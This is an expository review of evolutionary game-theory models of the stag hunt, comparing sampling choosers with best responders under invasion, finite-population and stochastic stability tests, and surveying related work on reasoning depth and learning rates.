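A best responder who thinks her partner has a 20 percent chance of hunting stag will always hunt hare. Her partner anticipates this and comes to expect hare. If the partner also maximizes her expected payoff, the probability each assigns to the other hunting stag falls to zero. A one-sample chooser with the same 20 percent belief still hunts stag 36 percent of the time. This is often a mistake by the standard of expected payoff, but it gives her partner a reason to think stag more likely. Two one-sample choosers raise each other's expectations in this way until both are certain of stag. They do better than best responders because their procedure cannot settle on both hunting hare.

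If two hunters are both best responders and start with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.1, the first begins by choosing stag, but her belief falls below 2/7 long before her partner's can rise to it, and they end up with hare. If the hunter who starts at 0.1 is instead a one-sample chooser, she has a 19 percent chance of choosing stag at first, and that chance rises as she imagines her partner choosing stag every time. The best responder's belief falls to about 0.296 and then recovers, and the pair hunts stag.

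But a one-sample chooser is sometimes a worse partner than a best responder. Suppose the first hunter is a best responder who starts out certain that her partner will hunt hare, while the partner's belief that she will hunt stag is 0.42. A best-responding partner chooses stag every time at first, which raises the first hunter's belief past 2/7 before the partner's own belief drops below it. A one-sample chooser with the same belief of 0.42 chooses stag only 66 percent of the time, so the first hunter's belief rises too slowly and the pair ends up hunting hare. With the payoffs above, such cases are less common than those in which a one-sample chooser gets the pair to hunt stag and a second best responder would not, so the mixed pair earns more than two best responders.

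### Who can invade whom

In a population of one-sample choosers, a resident earns 1 from nearly all its meetings and a best-responding mutant earns 0.901, so the residents are evolutionarily stable. In a population of best responders, a resident earns 0.886 and a one-sample mutant earns 0.901, so the mutants spread. Since one-sample choosers do better against both procedures, they earn more in any mixture of the two, and best responders could not displace them however many switched at once.

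The takeover would be slow. If one-sample choosers start as 1 percent of the population, they earn about 0.902, compared with 0.886 for the best responders. Under the replicator dynamics, they then need roughly 170 generations to become half of the population. Their advantage grows as they become more common, because they meet each other more often.

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty find that one-sample choosers resist best responders everywhere in the coordination-II range. This is because two one-sample choosers always earn 1, the highest payoff in the game, while a best responder always has a threshold above zero, so a pair that includes one will fail from at least a few starting beliefs.

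Best responders can resist one-sample choosers only in part of the range. That part can be worked out from the equations, because a best responder's behaviour depends on S and T only through her threshold θ. Two best responders fail from a share θ²/(1 − θ) of starting beliefs. Repeating the calculation for the mixed pair at different thresholds shows that the mixed pair fails more often than this only when θ is below about 0.078. Best responders are therefore stable only if they would hunt stag given an 8 percent chance that their partner will. For example, θ is 0.05 when S = −0.1 and T = −0.9.

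Even there, best responders have little protection. At θ = 0.05, a pair of best responders fails from 0.263 percent of starting beliefs, and a mixed pair fails from 0.268 percent. The invasion barrier is under 2 percent of the population, and it stays below 4.5 percent for smaller thresholds. In the same games, one-sample choosers could recover even after best responders had replaced more than 95 percent of them.

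Das Bairagya and Chakraborty ran the same contest between one-sample and two-sample choosers. They report that one-sample choosers are again stable throughout the range, and that two-sample choosers resist them over more of it than best responders do, but not all of it. Two-sample choosers don't resist them when S is below −1 and T is between 2S and S, where all-hare is stable for two-sample choosers. In that region, by the mean-field equations, a pair of two-sample choosers fails from about 10 percent of starting beliefs, but a mixed pair fails from only about 1 percent, so one-sample choosers can invade.

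In the rest of the range, including the case S = −1 and T = −1.5, every pairing of one-sample and two-sample choosers reaches joint stag and everyone earns 1. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty count the one-sample choosers as evolutionarily stable in these games too, but by Maynard Smith's definition they are only neutrally stable, since a two-sample mutant does as well as they do and can spread by chance. One-sample choosers clearly beat best responders, but they beat two-sample choosers only in one corner of the range.

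### Small bands, repeated mutation and random beliefs

These comparisons assume an infinite population and a single appearance of the mutant, and neither assumption suits a hunter-gatherer band. For finite populations, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty use the test that Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues proposed in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces someone chosen at random. A resident procedure in a population of size N is stable if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents, and if the mutant's chance of eventually taking over the whole population is below 1/N, the chance it would have without selection. The second requirement is needed because, as *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population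 models* shows, selection in a population of any finite size can favour a mutant's complete takeover even while it opposes the mutant's initial spread.

Let a be the payoff when two one-sample choosers meet, b what a one-sample chooser earns against a best responder, c what the best responder earns in that meeting, and d the payoff when two best responders meet. If the game has only a small effect on fitness, one-sample choosers are stable in a population of N when

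c(N − 1) < b + a(N − 2) and d(N − 2) + c(2N − 1) < b(N + 1) + a(2N − 4).

Since b and c are equal in this model, the conditions reduce to a > b and 2a > b + d for any N of three or more. The matrix above meets both. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty state the result for a population of any size, but when N = 2 the two sides of each condition are equal, so neither condition holds.

Selection in a small band would be weak, and luck would decide most contests between the two types. With 30 hunters and the game contributing 1 percent of fitness, a lone best responder's chance of taking over is about 1 percent below 1/30, according to the approximation that Nowak and colleagues derive. A lone one-sample chooser among best responders has a chance about 0.6 percent above 1/30.

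Repeated mutation calls for a different test. As Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out, an evolutionarily stable strategy need not be the one that lasts when random shocks keep arriving. They define a state as stochastically stable by where a system stays in the long run under such shocks. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty add constant random noise to the replicator dynamics, switched off only when everyone uses the same procedure, and look for the state near which the population spends its time as the noise becomes very small. The answer depends on a function I(p) of the share p of one-sample choosers, and the population favours the p that makes I highest. When b = c,

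I(1) − I(0) = (a − d)/12.

The outcome therefore depends only on how well each procedure does with its own kind. Two one-sample choosers always earn more than two best responders, so one-sample choosers are stochastically stable throughout the coordination-II range and best responders never are. This holds even at very low thresholds, where best responders can fend off a few mutants but would eventually lose to a steady supply of them.

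The last extension drops the assumption that mutants learn. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty let the mutant draw a new belief at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, in every round. A best responder of this kind hunts stag whenever her belief is above the threshold, which happens 5/7 of the time when S = −1 and T = −1.5. Her one-sample partner learns this frequency and hunts stag with probability (5/7)(2 − 5/7) = 45/49. They also consider a one-sample chooser with random beliefs, who hunts stag 2/3 of the time and whose learning partner does so 8/9 of the time. Such pairs never settle, so S and T now enter the payoffs directly:

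| Mutant | Two residents | Resident against mutant | Mutant against resident | Two mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best responder who learns | 1 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.886 |
| Best responder with random beliefs | 1 | 0.306 | 0.204 | 0 |
| One-sample chooser with random beliefs | 1 | 0.185 | 0.074 | −0.111 |

The residents, who are one-sample choosers that learn, are stable against both random mutants, in finite and infinite populations and under repeated mutation. This test is easier than the one they pass against best responders who learn, because a mutant with random beliefs keeps deserting partners who are hunting stag, which causes the largest payoff loss in this game.

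### A possible case in ants

If evolution favours choosing by a few trials, other animals might do it too. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty looked for it in ants with two ant biologists. In *A game played by tandem-running ants* (Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), they studied *Diacamma indicum*, a species in which informed ants lead nest-mates to a new nest one at a time. They built a bridge between the nests with a stretch only half a centimetre wide, where an ant returning alone for another follower would meet a leader and follower head-on. Sometimes the ants squeezed past each other. When they could not, the returning ant pushed forward for a while and then turned back towards the new nest, while the leader with a follower never gave way.

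Bairagya and colleagues treat the encounter as a coordination game, in which the two leaders make no progress unless they head for the same nest. They report that the ants' behaviour fits a sampling equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium, and call this a hint of procedural rationality. The evidence is thin, because they had to estimate the benefit of a successful move from the cost of walking and assumed that both leaders count the full benefit of each delivered follower. An inherited rule to turn back when travelling alone, which involves no sampling, would explain the observations equally well, since every blocked encounter ended the same way.

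## How far that result depends on its payoffs and its rivals

One-sample choosers hold out against best responders in the coordination-II game because two of them always end up hunting stag together. In an ordinary stag hunt, two of them don't always do so, and best responders can invade. If each player tries each action twice, the choosers can keep best responders out, but only if a stag is worth more than two hares. Even then, some other rivals can invade.

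### The same contest with ordinary stag-hunt payoffs

The figures in this section are new, unpublished calculations from the mean-field equations of Das Bairagya and Chakraborty. They change only the model's payoffs, to v = 5 for a joint stag and h = 2 for a hare. After rescaling, S = −2/3 and T = 0, and the best responder is indifferent at a belief of 0.4.

In this game, a one-sample chooser picks stag with a probability equal to her belief. For two of them the equations become

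dx/dτ = y − x and dy/dτ = x − y.

The sum of the two beliefs never changes, while the gap between them closes. Both beliefs therefore settle at the average of the starting beliefs, m, and each player goes on hunting stag with probability m, independently of the other. If they start at 0.3 and 0.7, they catch a stag together a quarter of the time, and half the time one of them waits for it alone. The expected payoff is m² + m(1 − m)(S + T). Over all starting beliefs, m² averages 7/24 and m(1 − m) averages 5/24, so two one-sample choosers earn

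7/24 + (5/24)(S + T) = 11/72, or about 0.15.

That is 2.46 in the original units, not much better than the 2 they would get from hunting hare. Luck in the early rounds would help them a little, because it pushes some pairs closer to agreement. If the starting belief counts as one round, the random version of the process gives them about 0.25 instead of 0.15.

A best responder does much better in this population than the resident one-sample choosers. She always chooses stag while her belief is above 0.4, which draws her partner's belief towards 1, and always chooses hare while her belief is below 0.4, which draws her partner's belief towards 0. The two always end up making the same choice, and they settle on stag from 65 percent of starting beliefs. She therefore earns 0.65, while the residents earn 0.15. Two best responders earn 0.73 from each other, so best responders do better than one-sample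 choosers against both types and take over from any starting share.

Best responders can invade a population of one-sample choosers in every stag hunt where a hare has a fixed value, and they take over completely when v > 2h. When v is below 2h, one-sample choosers survive as a minority, about 10 percent of the population with Skyrms's payoffs of 4 and 3. A one-sample chooser then earns more from a best responder than two best responders earn from each other (0.13 against 0.08), but she does badly with other one-sample choosers. One-sample choosers can keep best responders out only if a hare hunter gains a lot when her partner hunts stag. With S = −0.2 and T = 0.95, for example, one-sample choosers earn 0.45 from one another because they lose little when they fail to coordinate. A best responder hunts stag only if she is at least 80 percent sure that her partner will too, so she nearly always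 ends up with hare and earns 0.09.

Two-sample choosers, by contrast, choose stag with probability 2x − x² when v = 5 and h = 2. One-sample choosers do the same in the coordination-II game, so the earlier analysis applies, with h/v as the best responder's threshold. Two residents reach joint stag from every start except certainty of hare and earn 1, while a best responder who enters earns 0.79. Two-sample choosers can also invade a population of best responders, unless a hare is worth less than about 8 percent of a joint stag.

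When v is below 2h, two-sample choosers drift to hare instead. With v = 4 and h = 3, they earn 0 from one another. A best responder who enters their population earns 0.07, from the few starting beliefs at which she can still get her partner to switch to stag, so she invades. A population of best responders would still earn only 0.08.

The number of samples matters in an irregular way. With v = 5 and h = 2:

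| Residents | Residents against each other | Best responder against residents | Can she invade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample choosers | 0.15 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Two-sample choosers | 1 | 0.79 | No |
| Three-sample choosers | 0.50 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Four-sample choosers | 0.90 | 0.73 | No |

Four-sample choosers hold out because they move towards stag once 23 percent of their imagined partners hunt it, while a best responder needs 40 percent. Taking few samples doesn't guarantee a lower threshold, since three-sample choosers need about half.

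Residents can reach stag from every mixed start, as two-sample choosers do here, only if hare hunting is unstable. By the test of Arigapudi and colleagues, hare hunting is unstable among players who take k samples (k at least 2) only if v > kh. Protection can therefore be complete only when v > 2h, where stag is already risk-dominant and best responders already reach it more often than not. Weaker protection remains when h/v lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Three-sample choosers then still need only half their partners to hunt stag, while a best responder needs more than half, so they keep her out. But they reach stag from only half of the starting beliefs.

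### A rival who looks ahead

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty call the best responder "more rational" than the sampler, and in one respect she is, because she weighs payoffs by their probabilities. But she considers only the current imagined round. If she and a two-sample chooser both start with a belief of 0.2 in the game with v = 5 and h = 2, she picks hare and both end up with hare. If she had chosen stag in every imagined round, her partner's belief would have climbed towards 1 and both would have caught the stag.

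Das Bairagya and Chakraborty assume that both players know each other's type, the payoffs and the rule by which beliefs change. If she also knows the starting beliefs, she can work out where the process will end. If she used this knowledge, she would choose stag from the start against a sampler and earn 1. She could also lead a best responder to stag. If the best responder's belief starts at 0.1, it passes 0.4 once the number of imagined rounds has grown by half.

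Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal-Experience*, studied this kind of foresight in another learning model, adding one rational player to a large population of people who learn from their own experience and think only about the present. Changes in behaviour spread through such a population by contagion, so the rational player sometimes has an incentive to look beyond her immediate payoff.

The foresighted player can only match resident samplers who already hunt stag with one another, since no payoff in the game exceeds 1. Whether the samplers are evolutionarily stable therefore depends on how foresighted players do against each other. A sampler follows a mechanical rule that a foresighted player can predict, but two foresighted players are each trying to predict the other, and both can be correct whether they hunt stag together or hare together. If they sometimes settle on hare, samplers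 earn more against foresighted players than foresighted players earn against each other, and the samplers remain evolutionarily stable. If they always settle on stag, the samplers are only neutrally stable.

A player who always hunts stag has no such difficulty and needs no foresight. Partners who form beliefs about her, whether samplers or best responders, come to expect stag and hunt it too. She earns 1 against the resident samplers and 1 against her own kind, so the samplers are only neutrally stable against her. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's further tests do not favour the samplers either. When every payoff in the procedure matrix is 1, the two sides of each finite-population condition are equal, so the conditions fail, and the measure for repeated mutation favours neither type.

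In the ordinary stag hunt, a rival who always hunts stag outperforms one-sample residents. It earns 1 against them, while a best responder earns 0.65 against them and the residents earn 0.15 against each other.

### What happens after a tie

With only samplers and permanent stag hunters in the population, their shares change by chance and everyone keeps catching stags. Other mutants can give one type an advantage. If samplers take two samples, v = 5 and h = 2, and a few best responders appear, a permanent stag hunter earns 1 from each of them and a sampler earns 0.79, so permanent stag hunters increase. If the newcomers always hunt hare instead, samplers learn to expect this and hunt hare too, for a payoff of 0, while permanent stag hunters hunt stag alone and get −2/3. If both kinds of newcomer are present, permanent stag hunters gain on the samplers only when best responders outnumber hare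 hunters by more than about three to one.

This drift does not immediately endanger cooperation, because a lone hare hunter among stag hunters earns less than they do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defectors can easily take over a population of unconditional cooperators. But the drift does leave the population less protected. Hare hunters could take over from permanent stag hunters if 60 percent of the population switched to hare at once. They could never take over from two-sample choosers, who earn 1 from one another and do no worse than a hare hunter when they meet one. Permanent stag hunters would also keep hunting stag if stags became scarce and v fell below h, whereas two-sample choosers would switch to hare.

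*Evolutionary Stability of Behavioural Rules* (Khan, 2022) examines what can be stable when people play several games at once and any rule for choosing actions may enter. Rules can draw on the whole history of play, and they include best responding to past behaviour, imitating successful people and choosing at random. Khan finds that a mixture of rules is never stable, and that a single rule can be stable only if it leads everyone to the same action in each game. One-sample choosers fail this condition in the ordinary stag hunt because some of them hunt stag and others hare. Two-sample choosers who have all settled on stag meet it, but this does not prove that they are stable.

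Khan avoids the problem of ties by counting a mutation only if it changes what people do. By that standard, a permanent stag hunter who appears among samplers hunting stag is not a rival. This is reasonable if the question is whether stag hunting will last. But the claim that evolution favours less rational individuals depends on how the people who hunt stag choose their actions, which this standard leaves out.

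Inefficient residents are also easier to invade when more kinds of rivals are allowed. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes a mutant that uses a "secret handshake": it behaves like the residents when it meets them and cooperates when it meets its own kind. This mutant can invade best responders, who miss part of the available payoff when they meet each other, but not samplers who always reach stag, who already get all of it.

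### Known types

The best responder does badly against samplers partly because they recognize her and foresee that she will refuse to hunt stag.

The assumption that players know each other's type favours samplers. If instead nobody can tell types apart, everyone takes her partner for a resident. In a population of two-sample choosers with v = 5 and h = 2, an entering best responder imagines the encounter as one between two samplers. Her belief rises to 1, so she hunts stag as her best response, and her partner does the same. She earns 1, like everyone else, so the residents are only neutrally stable. Samplers also can no longer invade a population of best responders, because a sampler whom everyone takes for a best responder imagines the same encounter as the residents and acts as they do.

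One-sample choosers do worse than a best responder in this game even if nobody can tell types apart. Their beliefs still settle at the average m, and so does the belief of a best responder who meets one. The best responder hunts stag when m is above 0.4 and hare otherwise, which earns it 0.24 on average, compared with 0.15 for the residents.

The assumption matters less under Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's other reading of the model, in which members of a small band learn by watching each other. A best responder who keeps taking hares then gets a reputation for it, even if no one knows how she decides. But this reading makes another assumption less plausible, that beliefs settle before payoffs begin to have an effect.

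### Starting beliefs and the time they take to settle

The samplers' advantage comes entirely from pairs in which someone starts pessimistic. If everyone's belief began above 0.4 in the game with v = 5 and h = 2, best responders would reach stag every time, and all payoffs would be equal. Drawing beliefs evenly from 0 to 1 produces some pairs with a pessimistic player and some without.

A population with a history of hunting hare would start with less belief that a partner will hunt stag. If both players' beliefs are drawn evenly from below 0.4, two two-sample choosers still earn 1, two best responders earn 0, and a mixed pair earns about 0.03. Samplers are then much harder to displace, because a best responder who enters their population earns almost nothing while they earn 1 with each other. But samplers also gain little by entering a population of best responders, because a single sampler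 rarely gets a best responder to hunt stag from such a low start. Assuming that beliefs are spread evenly over the full range therefore understates how well samplers keep rivals out after a history of distrust, and overstates how fast they would spread initially.

Each player needs to know her partner's starting belief to run the imagined encounter. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty say that players need not know each other's starting beliefs, because the results average over all of them, but the modeller does that averaging, so it doesn't tell a player what her partner believes.

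Low starting beliefs also take a long time to rise. Under the mean-field equations, two two-sample choosers that begin at 0.01 after one round take about 100 rounds to reach 0.5 and nearly 10,000 to reach 0.99. This delay does no harm if the rounds are imaginary. If they are real hunts, as they could be in a small band, the two players earn less than steady hare hunters for about the first 30 rounds, because one of them keeps hunting stag alone. These slow, pessimistic cases are also the ones in which samplers differ from best responders.

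The model leaves such losses out by assuming that beliefs settle much faster than the population changes. Other evolutionary models make the same kind of assumption. In *Stable biased sampling* (Hafner, 2018), for example, behaviour changes quickly while selection acts slowly on ways of estimating probabilities from a sample. The assumption is harmless if people play the game many times in a generation, but it favours samplers if people play only a few times, because payoffs then depend on how players behave before their beliefs settle.

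### A price on sampling

Trying actions takes time and effort, which Das Bairagya and Chakraborty leave for future work to model. If every trial in every imagined round reduced the chooser's payoff by a fixed amount, the total reduction would grow without limit, because beliefs approach certainty only gradually. Suppose instead that a k-sample chooser's payoff falls by c for each of the 2k trials her procedure calls for, counted once per encounter, and that a best responder's payoff is not reduced.

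The protection against best responders survives a small payoff deduction, c, for each trial. With v = 5 and h = 2, two-sample choosers earn 1 − 4c from one another, and an entering best responder earns 0.79. The residents therefore keep best responders out as long as c is below 0.052, which is about 0.16 in the original units, or 8 percent of a hare. In the coordination-II game with S = −1 and T = −1.5, one-sample choosers keep them out with almost the same deduction per trial, up to 0.049.

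The result does not hold against a player who always hunts stag. She needs no trials, so she earns 1 while the resident two-sample choosers earn 1 − 4c. They would tie if trials did not reduce payoffs, but she can invade at any positive c. A one-sample chooser can also invade, because she reaches joint stag in every meeting with two-sample choosers and earns 2c more than they do. She does badly only against other one-sample choosers, so without players who always hunt stag, the population would settle at a small share of one-sample choosers, about 2.4 percent if c is 0.01.

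In the coordination-II game, deducting some payoff for each trial helps one-sample choosers against players who sample more. One-sample choosers who would otherwise tie with two-sample choosers now earn more and are evolutionarily stable against them. Whether the deduction helps them against best responders depends on how a best responder works out her expected payoffs. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty often treat her as a sampler with infinitely many trials, though they note that the two work differently. If she had to run all those trials, any deduction per trial would add up to an infinite loss. But if she instead multiplies a belief by a payoff from a table, she may need less effort than a sampler.

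Smead and Zollman (2009), in *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity*, proved a more general result about players who learn. Their learner discovers the best response to each partner in a repeated game and reaches a Nash equilibrium with other learners, but the ability to learn reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. In every symmetric game with two actions, some player with a fixed action can invade a population of such learners. In a stag hunt, a player who always hunts stag can invade, because the learners respond by hunting stag and she gets the same catch without the deduction. Learners also cannot survive in a stable mixture with other types in a stag hunt. In a simulated coordination game with payoffs from 0 to 3 and a deduction of 0.1 for learning, learners spread at first from most starting populations because they adapt to whomever they meet. Once they were common, players who always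 took the better action replaced them.

Smead and Zollman found an exception when learning lowers a player's payoff only through mistakes made while exploring. These mistakes also hurt the learner's partner, even if that partner's action is fixed. Learners can then be stable in some coordination games, provided that a player who hunts hare while their partner hunts stag gets almost as much as each player gets when both hunt stag. With v = 5 and h = 2, learners would be stable only if they made mistakes in more than 60 percent of rounds, but Smead and Zollman consider only rates below 50 percent.

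Flexible players whose flexibility lowers their payoff could also protect themselves by treating permanent stag hunters worse than they treat each other. Dridi's *Plasticity in evolutionary games* models flexible players who detect their partner's type before choosing. If detection doesn't lower their payoff, they can hunt stag with stag hunters and each other, and hare with hare hunters, and every mixture of flexible players and permanent stag hunters is neutrally stable. If detection lowers their payoff at all, flexible players cannot invade either fixed type. They can still be stable once established, but only if they sometimes hunt hare when they meet a permanent stag hunter. In Dridi's example, the payoff is 8 for hunting stag together and 0 for hunting it alone, and flexibility reduces a player's payoff by 0.3, so hunting hare in about 4 percent of these meetings is enough to keep permanent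 stag hunters out. A two-sample chooser cannot discriminate this way, because she becomes more likely to hunt stag the more reliably her partner does.

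## Whether simpler players win in other models of learning and reasoning

Few-sample choosers can do well against best responders because a lucky trial may lead them to hunt stag at odds a best responder would refuse. Players can also be simpler in that they think fewer steps ahead, respond weakly to differences in payoff, learn slowly, or do the same thing every time. In the stag hunt, most of these simpler players tie with more sophisticated rivals or survive alongside them. They win outright mainly when sophistication lowers the rival's payoff or leads it to make extra mistakes.

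### Depth of reasoning

*Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009), an early version of the 2012 paper, analyzes a model in which each player believes that everyone else reasons less deeply than she does, and she knows how common each lower level is. Level-0 players choose at random. In a two-action stag hunt, players at every higher level make the risk-dominant choice. Under the replicator dynamics, level 0 dies out in any coordination game, and the other levels keep their initial proportions relative to one another.

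Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, added "dumb" players, who do not reason and always take the same action. A smart-1 player knows the payoffs and how many dumb players take each action. She assumes nothing about anyone else, and rules out any action that could not be a best response given what she knows. A smart-2 player also knows what the smart-1 players do, and so on. If more than one action remains, the player chooses between them using an inherited order of preference.

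Suppose that v = 5 and h = 2, that 30 percent of the population always hunts stag, and that 20 percent always hunts hare. A smart-1 player knows only that between 30 and 80 percent of her partners hunt stag. She would be indifferent at 40 percent, so she cannot rule out either action. If smart-1 players make up another 30 percent of the population and two thirds of them prefer stag, a smart-2 player knows that at least half of her partners hunt stag, so she does too. She then earns more than the smart-1 players who chose hare, but no more than the dumb players who always hunt stag.

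Stahl writes that "being right is just as good as being smart". He proved that dumb players never die out in this model as long as smartness has an upper limit. If players also lose some payoff for being smart, and this loss grows without limit as smartness rises, all players above some level die out. These results assume that everyone keeps playing the same game. Stahl expects that dumb players would do worse if the game varied, but argues that they could keep up by inheriting a separate action for each kind of game they can recognize.

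Deeper reasoning does help when a player gains by staying one step ahead of her partner. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a sum of money. Both receive the lower sum, but the player who named it gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty, so each wants to go slightly below the other. Mohlin found that in games like this the deepest reasoners take over if players cannot see how deeply others reason. If deeper reasoners can recognize shallower ones, however, the shallower ones can survive, because two equally deep reasoners push each other down to the lowest sum. In the stag hunt, a player does best by doing the same as her partner, so she has no such reason to stay a step ahead.

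The same difference matters when clever players can deceive others. In Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, a player with a higher cognitive level sometimes misleads a lower-level partner about what she will do, but each level reduces her payoff. An outcome that gives players the highest total payoff is stable if the gain from deserting it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest available ratio between the cost of a higher level and its chance of fooling the most naive players. If a level costs 0.1 and works half the time, for example, the ratio is 0.2, and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is stable only if a defector gains less than 0.2. In a stag hunt, deserting a stag hunter brings no gain, so joint stag hunting is stable however cheap deception is. (The theorem assumes no exact ties between payoffs, so the two hare payoffs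 would have to differ slightly.)

### When each step of reasoning can go wrong

Shallow reasoners can outperform deeper ones if reasoning is unreliable. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied this in the centipede game in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*. Two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. In the main version, the pot doubles at each of six steps. A level-0 player aims for her own highest possible payoff without considering her partner. A player at each higher level works out the best response to the level below, but makes an error with probability ε at every step of the reasoning.

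Saponara and colleagues estimated the error rate per reasoning step, ε, by fitting the model to two human experiments, then let players with different reasoning depths compete in a population of 100. When ε was about 0.06 and selection was strong, two-step reasoners became the most common, with 60 to 68 percent of the population. One-step and three-step reasoners followed, and four-step and five-step reasoners disappeared. When ε was about 0.19, one-step reasoners took over completely. The model did not penalize deeper reasoning directly, but errors accumulated with depth. At ε = 0.19, a one-step reasoner has an 81 percent chance of making no error, compared with 35 percent for a five-step reasoner.

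The winning players were biased as well as shallow in their reasoning. The most successful type made errors only in favour of continuing towards the larger pots. This bias gave almost no advantage in a four-step game, where the pot has less room to grow. The type that takes the money at the first opportunity, the choice that follows from full game-theoretic reasoning, never became established.

Accumulating errors would also favour shallow reasoners in the stag hunt, because they have fewer steps in which to go wrong. Suppose level 0 chooses at random and each later step goes wrong with probability 0.06. With v = 5 and h = 2, level-1 players hunt stag 94 percent of the time, level-2 players 89 percent and level-5 players 76 percent. Against level-1 partners, a level-1 player earns 4.54 on average and a level-5 player earns 4.06. Level 1 does best in any mixture of these types, because stag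 is the better choice whenever more than 40 percent of partners hunt it. With v = 4 and h = 3, level-1 players also do best, but by hunting hare more reliably, since deeper reasoners more often hunt stag by mistake, usually alone.

### How strongly a learner responds to payoffs

A player can also be simple by paying little attention to which action pays better. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, modelled pairs who play the same game many times. In each round, one player at random compares her payoff with what the other action would have earned against her partner's current action. If switching would change her payoff by d, she switches with probability

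1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

The number β measures how effectively a player learns. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and at very high β she switches whenever switching would raise her payoff. Her payoff is averaged over the whole process, including rounds in which the players fail to coordinate, whereas in Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's basic model payoffs depend only on where the pair ends up.

More effective learners do not always earn more. Couto and colleagues show this in the snowdrift game, where someone has to do a job and each player would rather the other did it. When they paired a less effective learner (β = 5) with a more effective one (β = 15), the less effective learner earned 0.86 and the more effective one earned 0.52. The more effective learner responded better to her partner's behaviour, so she did the job more often. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, however, the more effective learner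 earned more because she defected more often.

The outcome in the stag hunt depends on which equilibrium is risk-dominant. The table gives new calculations from Couto and colleagues' equations for learners with β = 5 and β = 1, using rescaled payoffs. In the first game, v = 5 and h = 2, so stag is risk-dominant. The second game is the stag hunt that Couto and colleagues use as their main example. In it, a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 0.9, almost as much as when both hunt stag, and hare is risk-dominant.

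| Learner | Partner | v = 5, h = 2 | S = −0.8, T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | β = 5 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| β = 5 | β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| β = 1 | β = 5 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

With v = 5 and h = 2, the less effective learner earns slightly more than her partner when the two types meet (0.44 against 0.43), but this doesn't help her spread. In a population of effective learners, she earns 0.44 while the residents earn 0.83 from each other. In a population of ineffective learners, an effective newcomer earns 0.43 while the residents earn 0.31. The effective learner therefore takes over from any starting share. Couto and colleagues find the same for small changes in β. Where stag is risk-dominant, evolution keeps raising β without limit, and joint stag hunting becomes more common as β rises.

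In the second game, each type can invade the other. Two effective learners nearly always hunt hare and earn 0.03. A less effective learner who enters sometimes hunts stag without good reason, and her partner often follows, so she earns 0.08. Her partner gains much more, 0.29, partly by taking hares while she waits for the stag. Less effective learners would settle at about 43 percent of the population. With Skyrms's payoffs of 4 and 3, where a hare hunter gains nothing from her partner's stag hunting, the same calculation gives about 45 percent.

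When Couto and colleagues let β evolve freely in this second game, the population first moved to a β of about 3 and then split. One group became less and less effective, choosing almost at random, and the other became more effective. Average payoffs rose after the split. Simple learners thus survive in a game where hare hunting is otherwise hard to escape, and they benefit the whole population. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's one-sample choosers do even better in the coordination-II game, where they drive out best responders completely.

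### Slow learners and useful mistakes

The learners in Couto and colleagues' model know what the other action would have earned. Those in *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) know only what they have received. Two agents play a stag hunt with each other over and over without seeing the payoffs in advance. Each starts with a 50 percent chance of choosing either action. After round N, the probability p of the action an agent has just taken rises to

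p + α(1 − p) · Π / (vN),

where Π is the total payoff that action has brought so far, v is the payoff for a joint stag, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. An agent who hunts stag alone in the first round receives nothing, so her probabilities do not change. An agent who takes a hare always becomes more likely to take another.

When a stag is worth four hares (v = 4 and h = 1), pairs with the fastest learning rate, α = 1, end up hunting stag about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for pairs with α = 0.1. Error-free pairs always end up doing the same thing, so these figures are the shares of simulated pairs that settle on stag.

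Fast learners fail because they commit too early. With α = 1, a quarter of pairs happen to hunt stag together in the first round, and they become certain of stag immediately and permanently. But an agent who begins by hunting hare ten times in a row has only a 3 percent chance of trying stag next. With α = 0.1, one joint stag hunt raises the chance of hunting stag to just 55 percent, and ten hare hunts lower it to 39 percent. Slow learners keep trying both actions long enough to discover how much a joint stag hunt is worth.

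If one agent has α = 1, the pair still becomes more likely to settle on stag as the other agent's learning rate falls. The slow agent remains willing to hunt stag after a run of hares, which gives the fast agent more chances to share in a successful stag hunt.

Mistakes have a similar effect. In another set of simulations, each agent learns at the fastest rate but takes the opposite of its chosen action with probability μ. The probability of choosing stag is highest when μ is 0.2 to 0.3 for both agents. It declines at higher error rates and returns to near the error-free level when μ is 1 for both. If one agent's error rate stays in the best range, the probability is about 75 percent even when the other agent's error rate is 1. Slow learners (α = 0.1) get good results with any error rate up to about 0.5.

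However, the errors continue after the agents have learned, which lowers their payoffs. Suppose both agents have learned to always choose stag, but errors make each take the opposite action a quarter of the time. They then hunt stag together in only 56 percent of rounds, and each earns an average of 2.5 per round, including what they earn from hare. Fast, error-free learners earn the same average if half of the pairs settle on stag for 4 and half on hare for 1. An error rate of 0.25 therefore makes agents choose stag more often without making them better off. Slow learning doesn't have this lasting drawback, although slow learners lose more rounds to failed coordination before they settle.

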